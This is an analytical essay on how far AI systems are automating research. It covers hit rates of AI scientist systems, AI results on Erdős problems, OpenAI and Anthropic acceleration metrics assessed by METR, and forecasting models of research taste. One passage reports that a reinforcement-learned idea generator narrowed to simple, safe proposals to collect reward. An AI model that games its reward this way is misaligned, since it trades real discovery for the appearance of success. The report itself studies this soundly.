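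Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task and report a success rate of effectively zero. If that means no hits in 300 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The ideas that DeepScientist selected succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time when the three tasks count equally, so its selection at least doubled the hit rate and may have raised it much more. The 3,800 ideas that it dropped could still contain a couple of dozen advances, but probably not hundreds. Career records don't allow even this rough an estimate for the ideas that scientists drop.

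Experts examined 300 failed tests and found that about 60 per cent had stopped early because of mistakes in the code, so those failures are not evidence against the ideas. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 450 of the 1,108 tests actually tested an idea, and nearly 5 per cent of those succeeded. A better programmer with the same ideas might have had more than twice as many successes, unless the ideas whose code failed were worse than the rest. DeepScientist used Claude 4 Opus to write its code, and newer models program much better.

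The advances varied in size. The new text detector took half the time to make its decisions and raised the standard score from 0.80 to 0.86, where guessing gets 0.5. Text generation improved by only 1.9 per cent. Accuracy at finding the agent at fault rose from 12 to 29 per cent on the harder half of the benchmark, but the old method already reached 19 per cent when run on Claude 4 Sonnet.

The 21 advances led to five papers, or one for about every 220 tests DeepScientist ran. Three human reviewers gave the papers an average rating of 5.00, almost the same as the 5.08 average for 2025 submissions to ICLR, a major AI conference.

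### Sixteen processors for a week

In a separate experiment, Weng and colleagues ran DeepScientist for one week on different numbers of GPUs, the processors that run AI models. They describe the relation between compute and discoveries as near-linear.

| GPUs | Advances found | Advances expected if proportional to GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.1 |
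| 16 | 11 | 8.3 |

The counts are compatible with either a straight line or a curve that bends upwards. Weng and colleagues suggest that adding GPUs makes each one more productive, because the work on each can build on successes and failures from the others. But with only 16 advances in total, luck could explain any upward bend.

The experiment provides little evidence about what a company would gain by running a hundred times as many tests. It covers only a 16-fold range, and each GPU worked on a different weakness of the published method. A method has a limited number of weaknesses, so additional GPUs would eventually duplicate each other's work. The experiment also counted any result that beat the baseline as an advance, and the number of results above a fixed bar should grow in proportion to the number of independent attempts, however small the improvements are.

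Advances may have become harder to find. The 16 GPUs used about 2,700 GPU-hours in their week, or 245 per advance, while the main project used over 20,000, or about 950 per advance. This is consistent with the easy improvements coming first, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

### Learning from every test

DeepScientist dropped most ideas before testing them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that tried to test all its ideas and used the results to generate the next batch. It worked on two tasks with reliable scores. The pre-training task was to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, starting from code adapted from the public competition that Cunningham and Shetty studied. The post-training task was to make a small existing model better at mathematics.

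The search ran for ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round in pre-training and 50 in post-training. After the first round, half the ideas combined and varied earlier successes, and the other half had to be completely new. The share of new ideas then fell gradually. This is a form of evolutionary search, in which the better candidates in one generation become the material for the next.

| | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
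|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (minutes) | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

In post-training, the search roughly matched the human result, which came from a student on a Stanford course. In pre-training, the search nearly halved the training time, but the human result was about nine times faster than the search's. The pre-training comparison favors the human side, because many competitors had been improving each other's code for a year and a half.

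In pre-training, three rounds of 80 ideas from GPT-5, with results fed back between rounds, produced a much better method than 240 ideas generated without feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. Sonnet found the winning post-training method by the second round after the start, by removing parts of the standard algorithm and tuning the settings.

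The same project tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it is more likely to produce ideas like its successful ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, generated batches of ideas and received each idea's test result as a reward. For ideas about post-training, average accuracy rose from 25 to 34 per cent over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each batch did not improve.

In pre-training, this happened because the model's ideas became less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of two simple changes, and after 68 rounds 119 of them were. Ideas that crashed earned no reward, and complicated ideas crashed more often, so the model learned to propose simple changes that would run. A company that trained its models this way could raise its hit rate while lowering its chance of an exceptional discovery.

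### One agent and a hundred experiments

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, logged every experiment by a single agent that worked for ten weeks on an image-recognition network with an unusual form of attention. It tested one change at a time, kept the change if the score improved, and otherwise undid it. These are its first 42 experiments:

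| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |

Overall, the agent kept 36 per cent of these changes, a hit rate about 19 times DeepScientist's. But it only had to beat its own latest version, which began as a weak design, while DeepScientist had to beat published methods. The first change it kept was to add a standard component that the original design lacked, and this provided about 80 per cent of the improvement on this set of images.

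Some of the later hits may be due to chance. The test set has 10,000 images, so a gain of 0.17 percentage points means 17 more correct answers. The agent generally ran each change once, and a lucky run can easily produce a difference of that size.

The agent made progress again after Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers. In the next phase it kept 38 per cent of its changes, and about three-quarters of its experiments altered the network's code, compared with 5 per cent before. The researchers had also changed its instructions to allow such alterations, so the papers may not be the only cause. In the last phase, on a much larger set of images, it kept only two of 18 changes and gained 0.26 points in total.

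In the log from this last phase, the agent repeatedly notes that it needs a fundamentally different approach and then proposes another variation on its current design. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rule that decides which changes are kept. A new approach often starts out worse than a well-tuned old one, and an agent that must undo every change that makes results worse can't develop it.

Many overnight experiment loops keep a change only if it improves the score. In *autoresearch*, a popular example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training script and tests each edit by training a model for about five minutes, which allows nearly a hundred experiments in an eight-hour night (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), such loops tend to settle into small refinements of the current best version unless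 they get direction from outside. Evolutionary search reduces this problem by reserving some attempts for new ideas, but it can also get stuck, as it did with GPT-5 and Sonnet.

### Mathematics and the Erdős problems

Progress in mathematics doesn't need GPU-hours for every test, and a proof checker can confirm success within seconds. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the search for new battery materials. Simulating a material can take hours and only estimates its stability, and making the material can take months.

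AI systems have made many attempts on the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google DeepMind's system Aletheia went through about 700 that were listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. It solved four and found existing solutions to nine others in obscure papers.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) criticises the combined figure of 13 successes in 700 attempts because it mixes proofs with literature searches and because some of the 700 problems were not really open. Larger totals have the same defect. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, but mostly by searching the literature. Finding a lost proof is useful, but it is little evidence of how often a system can find a new one. Aletheia's success rate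 for proofs alone was about 0.6 per cent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts, including failures, that shows a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each, with $300 of compute and up to 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in the proof-checking language Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

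Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Counting all its attempts, it solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The chance of success in these attempts differed greatly between problems. The model could solve some problems almost every time and most of them never, much as Cunningham and Shetty's apple pickers can reach some apples and not others. It solved number 74 six times out of six. If every attempt had independently had the overall success rate of 7 per cent, the chance of that would have been about one in seven million. The six disproofs of number 74 used three different arguments, so the attempts varied, but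 more in how they solved a problem than in which problems they could solve.

A single attempt at conjecture 548 or 571 would probably have failed, so repetition can help at the margin. But every successful attempt on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so longer attempts may have mattered more than extra ones. The longer attempts were also expensive. The original test cost about $20,000 for two solutions, and reaching five cost over $220,000.

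Without a proof checker, even counting the hits would be slow. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished problems with known solutions and accepts ordinary written proofs. In its second round, four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and 30 experts reviewed them, with two or three reading each solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed. Checking 4,000 solutions the same way would take around 10,000 expert reviews.

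### More attempts or better ones?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a figure that is usually missing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, have full solutions and another 27 per cent have solutions to special cases.

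| Campaign | Problems attempted | Fully solved | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | about 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

OpenAI's model solved nearly 60 times as many problems as Aletheia. It attempted about six times as many and succeeded about ten times as often, so its higher success rate contributed more to the difference than its larger number of attempts. The two systems attempted different problems, but OpenAI's were hardly easier. Leech and colleagues call them major open problems and rate at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal.

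GPT-6 Astra had solved only five of Bloom's 68 conjectures after more than $220,000 of attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* web page, OpenAI's October release solved many of the others at once. Changing the model probably achieved much more than further attempts with the older one would have. Part of the gain may have come from easier conditions, since GPT-6 Astra had to write its proofs in Lean within its budget, whereas OpenAI could add Lean versions later.

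Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this much compute would cost $100 to $1,000.

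But a single prompt may lead to many attempts. In three hours, a model may produce millions of words of reasoning and abandon one approach after another, as a mathematician does on paper. A "better" attempt may therefore contain a larger search, in which the model decides when to give up on an approach. OpenAI released summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, too few to show how much of the progress came from searching more and how much from choosing better approaches.

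A system that relied on trying huge numbers of cases should do best at finding counterexamples, because a single example settles the question. But only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements and need an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a large step towards the then unproved Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, from which Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. According to the proof's own description, its contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. AI models' tendency to combine existing work, which looked like a weakness in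 research proposals, can evidently produce very important mathematics when a proof checker can reject the combinations that fail.

### Failures that nobody counts

The average of three hours per result covers only the successes. If the failed problems took as long, OpenAI used over 30 hours for every set of results it published and about 50 for every full solution. The true figures could be higher, because a successful attempt can stop when it finds a proof. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-6 Astra's two successes finished within the budget, while the other attempts continued to the limit or beyond.

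The choice of problems also changes the rate. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the October results, counting partial solutions. OpenAI said how many problems it attempted, but the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, complains that AI successes are usually reported without the failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claims that AI helped to settle an open problem, and says the list is not a definitive count. Such a list can show what AI can do, but not how many attempts a company should expect to pay for.

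Even studies that report every attempt can mislead if unsuccessful studies are never published. Suppose that 50 groups each test 20 ideas, with a true hit rate of 1 per cent. About nine groups will get at least one hit. If only those nine publish, they will report about ten hits in 180 tests, or about 5.5 per cent. DeepScientist's 1,108 tests are too many for luck to distort the rate this much, but a similar system that found nothing might never have been written up.

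Bisht and colleagues propose a central register where researchers would record AI-generated hypotheses before testing them, so that failures would be counted too. They also cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

Automated systems could fill such a register with little extra work, because their logs already contain the failures. But AI companies have a reason not to share these records. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they would help competitors choose experiments.

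## What AI companies have measured in their own research

AI companies keep their experiment logs private, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some summary figures. Most measure activity, such as how long agents run and how much code people produce, and a few measure results, such as how fast the companies' models improve. Here, "output" means experiments, although the companies have published more about code and agent use.

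### More agent work, but not many more experiments

In September, OpenAI reported that over the summer its agents had overtaken its human researchers in total working time. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used over $7,000. OpenAI counted managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers. In its November report, the median was $2,400 a day.

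Agent working time is a poor measure of research, because an agent can spend a day on a dead end and several agents can repeat each other's work. The number of experiments is closer to a count of research attempts. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

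Since then the growth seems to have slowed. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong read OpenAI's November charts as showing about ten times as much agent use as in July and a similarly steep rise in code per contributor, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

A shortage of compute could explain this. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments, and over the next week the processor capacity allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly used about 85 per cent of the freed capacity for other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. If the processors are always busy, more agents can't add many experiments, but they can make each one more informative, for instance by finding bugs before the run starts. Coding mistakes stopped about 60 per cent of the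 failed DeepScientist tests that experts examined.

### Which tasks agents can finish

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied by type of task, and was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for those that involved writing code to serve models.

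An agent that correctly tests a bad idea counts as successful because it completed its task, so these successes are not hits in the sense of better methods. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers have learned which tasks suit agents, the rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved. It will understate the agents' improvement if researchers now give them harder work.

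OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. Agents seem particularly good at fixing research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

People at OpenAI still choose what to work on. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. If a researcher spends 10 per cent of the week deciding what to try, and agents make the other 90 per cent ten times as fast, what used to take a week takes 19 per cent of one. The researcher can then do about five times as much, but deciding takes up more than half of their time. Even infinitely fast agents could only raise the gain to tenfold.

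### How fast Anthropic's models have improved

The most thorough outside study of results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

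A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once puts old and new models on one scale, even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. Anthropic's version, AECI, includes models that the company has not released.

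METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period. Epoch AI found a similar rate of 14 points a year for the best public models after September 2024, so Anthropic's earlier pace doesn't look unusually slow.

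Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A faster trend is also easy to confuse with a single jump. Anthropic introduced the Mythos family, which is larger than its Opus models, during the period of faster growth. If Mythos was better mainly because it was bigger, growth could soon slow again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone fit this explanation but argues that the unreleased ones don't. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. If so, Anthropic still sped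 up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version of the index, points out that most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score less certain, and that few models and tests link Anthropic's internal data to the public data. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

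### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration on the public index, with the best scores improving 90 per cent faster from April 2024. That was roughly when companies began to focus on reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI agents could do little research then, so a new approach to training, developed by people, seems to have raised the pace about as much as everything that happened at Anthropic in the past year. That fits the view that a few exceptional ideas matter more than many ordinary ones.

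METR therefore had to rule out other causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed an earlier upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers.

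If the 80 per cent figure is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. AI would then be making research at Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, a large effect but smaller than the headline figure.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work.

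Anthropic has also described its research speed-up differently in public and in private. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in its private report was just below two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

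METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found research taste to be in short supply. AECI can't settle this either, because a rising score on well-specified tasks could come from better choices of experiments, more experiments, or fewer mistakes in running them.

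### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI has published a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, called pretraining loss. A language model learns to predict text before it learns to be an assistant, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is low if the model gives the correct next piece of text a high probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that this ability to predict is behind most of what modern AI can do, and gives OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5.

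*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct text rose by 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

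gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a less exciting explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers had made steady progress that only became visible when the company solved its problems with scaling.

Half a year at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.078, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate, so two years of delayed progress at the old rate would not be enough to explain the speedup. But the old rate was slow partly because OpenAI could not scale up, so the backlog of useful ideas and unused compute may have been larger than that rate implies. Thirteen models are too few to determine how much of the speedup came from the backlog and how much from AI's help with research.

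*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also leaves out the later stage of training, reinforcement learning. In an example from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

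Loss can also break its trend when measured capability does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from December on why this happened with OpenAI's loss while two capability indexes stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text, as they do when they reason at length. The sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

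### Eight times the code, twice the progress

The published figures allow a rough comparison of activity with results:

| | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI use by the median OpenAI researcher | $600 a day in August, $2,400 in the November report |
| Activity | Code per Anthropic engineer | 8 times as much as before AI |
| Attempts | Experiments per OpenAI researcher | Record high in August, little growth since |
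| Results | Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times as fast (1.4 with all developers) |
| Results | Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times as fast |

If the extra code had caused all of Anthropic's extra progress, each doubling of code would have raised the pace of progress by about 24 per cent. If code measured attempts and the hit rate were constant, each doubling would have doubled the pace, but code is a bad measure of attempts. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

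Cotra works in the other direction, from progress back to labour. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three to double total growth from two to four, so they must improve three times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

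Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple that pace. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimates that they would need to work about ten times as fast, though this figure is very uncertain.

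The answer depends heavily on the assumed square root. If compute matters more and discovery grows with the cube root of labour, researchers would need to work 8 to 27 times as fast. Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up is close to the roughly twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff report informally. But people are bad at estimating such speed-ups. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

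Grendel1209 draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same kind of comparison. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's researchers should be much more productive too, and the flat number of experiments suggests that they aren't. This is a reasonable challenge to METR's estimate, but it assumes that researchers learned no more from an experiment in November than from one in July. With compute scarce, one would expect agents to help researchers choose and code their experiments better.

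A ratio of progress to code cannot separate quantity from quality, because compute, staff and the models all changed in the same year. A better model both writes more code and makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and the ratio attributes both effects to quantity. A model's capability score also reflects research done months earlier, when agents were weaker, so some of the benefit of this autumn's activity has yet to appear.

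Public discoveries are a partial check on the companies' figures. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were discovering security flaws in software much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. The discovery of optimisations, which include the improvements AI researchers look for, had not sped up dramatically. The paper came out before OpenAI published its hundreds of mathematical results in October. Public discoveries may also leave out some advances in AI research, because a company that finds a way to train models with less compute has good reason to keep it secret.

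## How forecasting models weigh quantity against taste

AI companies' published figures don't separate the number of experiments from their quality, but anyone who models AI research has to estimate both. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in December 2025 and has revised several times. It divides the automation of research into coding, which lets a company run more experiments, and taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. In this section, "output" means the number of experiments run.

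### From experiments to progress

At the centre of the model is a multiplication:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

In the model, taste is the average value of an experiment, on a scale where the median human researcher scores 1. Doubling taste helps exactly as much as doubling throughput. If taste stays the same, ten times as many experiments give ten times the research effort, which is in effect the equal-odds baseline applied to experiments.

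Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and both have diminishing returns. Ten times as much coding labour counts as only about three times as much, because some tasks can't be divided among programmers working in parallel. Ten times as much compute counts as about four and a half times as much. In the model, labour and compute are slight complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

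Research effort raises software efficiency, S. If S doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. S grows according to

rate of change of S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is research effort divided by S^β. So β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found this happening in chips, crops and medicines. In December, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used a median β of 0.315. At that value, each time S doubles, keeping the same percentage growth takes 24 per cent more research effort.

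In the model, the coding ability and taste of AI systems both depend on "effective compute", which is S multiplied by training compute. Better software therefore produces better AI researchers, who improve the software further.

### How much better is the best researcher?

The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, and that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. This ratio is based on the forecasters' judgement and a survey of only 12 people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland raised the ratio to 4 after seeing early results from Jaffe and Sherburn's study of experimental taste. Kokotajlo also uses 4, and Halstead uses 4.35.

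The top researcher in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a ratio of 3.7 between their taste and the median researcher's means that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The 12 answers fit this pattern within the human range, because taste rose by about the same factor per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top.

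The model applies the same rule to AI systems that are better than any person. The formula gives 3.7 times the median researcher's taste at about three standard deviations above the median, so at about nine it gives 3.7³, or about 50 times. No human has ever been nine standard deviations above the median at anything that follows a normal distribution, so there is nothing to check this figure against. The model caps taste, which makes growth slower than exponential at high levels, but the cap is also a guess.

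In the model, a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. With a ratio of 3.7, the average in a company of 1,000 people is about 1.09, and the three best researchers contribute only about 1 per cent of the total. That share seems too small, because senior researchers often choose what other people work on. If those three chose every experiment, the company's taste would be about 3.7, more than three times the average.

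The choice between these assumptions also affects when AI taste starts to matter. Under averaging, AI helps as soon as it is better than the worst researchers, because it replaces them first. If a company's best people choose all the experiments, AI taste makes no difference until it is better than theirs, and then it improves every experiment at once. The forecasters considered changing the averaging but did not do so before publication. A more faithful version would have to track how much compute each researcher controls.

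### A comparison with Q

Q, the personal factor that multiplies the impact of a scientist's papers, offers a rough check on the ratio. Among Sinatra and colleagues' physicists, the logarithm of Q had a variance of 0.21, so its standard deviation was √0.21, or about 0.46. At 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a physicist's Q is therefore

e^(3.1 × 0.46) ≈ 4.1

times the median. This is remarkably close to 3.7, and even closer to the forecasters' newer estimates.

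But the agreement is weak evidence, because the two numbers measure different things. Q is based on citations of published papers, after scientists have dropped their worst ideas, while taste in the model describes the value of all experiments, including failures. Q also reflects writing, reputation and a good laboratory, none of which would make an experiment more informative.

The comparison also assumes that a paper with four times the citations is worth four times as much. The ratio would be about 2 if value grew with the square root of citations, and about 8 if it grew with citations to the power of 1.5. The spread of Q is also uncertain. The variance of 0.38 that Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra found for physicists gives a ratio of 6.7.

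The two groups of researchers also differ. AI companies choose theirs carefully, which should narrow the gap between the median and the best. Sinatra's physicists were selected more loosely, since they only had to have kept publishing for at least 20 years. Because the numbers could differ for so many reasons, a Q ratio of 2 or 10 would not have been a good reason to reject 3.7 either.

### When better taste produces better taste

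If AI does all of a company's research and the company adds no more compute or coding labour, progress can speed up only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters call this speed-up a taste-only singularity.

Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, effective compute grows only through S, so taste is proportional to S^m. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β), so growth keeps accelerating if m is greater than β and slows otherwise.

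Lifland's medians in December were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At these values, each doubling of S raises taste by 19 per cent but raises the effort needed by 24 per cent, so each doubling of taste takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. Both estimates are very uncertain, though, and m was greater than β in 38 per cent of Lifland's simulations.

The table shows how much difference m makes. In every row, β is 0.315, throughput is constant, and S initially grows at a rate that would multiply it by five in a year. The figures are multiples of the starting value of S.

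| | S after 2 years | S after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Taste never improves (m = 0) | 9 | 55 |
| Lifland's median in December (m = 0.248) | 18 | 620 |
| Faster improvement in taste (m = 0.4) | 43 | 770,000 |

In the last row, S would become infinite after about seven years, which is impossible. In the full model, limits on taste and software efficiency prevent this.

Lifland made small changes in August that pointed toward a faster forecast. According to the appendix of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he raised both the ratio and the rate at which AI moves up the human range, by about a tenth. Together these changes raise m by about 16 per cent, which would bring December's median to 0.29, still below β.

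Jaffe and Sherburn tried a larger change, based on their study of the compute multiplier, which measures how little experiment compute a model needs to match an expert. They found that the leading models' multiplier had recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Kokotajlo's parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points. Using the faster rate raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

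They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing problems, which they did not test, improves as quickly as skill at choosing experiments for a given problem, and that taste improves at the same rate in large projects as on tasks that need one processor and have a quick, reliable score. It also relies on the compute multiplier, which has grown much faster than the quality of the models' final results.

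Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into an economic model from Cunningham and others, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*. In that model, algorithmic progress sustains itself if each extra point on the capability index raises research effort by about 17 per cent. The economists estimated an increase of only about 9 per cent, without counting taste. With taste added, progress sustains itself across most of the range they considered, but only if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. On these numbers, a company would gain much less from excellent AI taste if people still did a large part of the work.

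### Near-full automation without a taste term

Thomas Kwa doubts that a forecast needs so much detail. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he uses eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and leaves out taste as a separate skill. The rate of progress in software is

(L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

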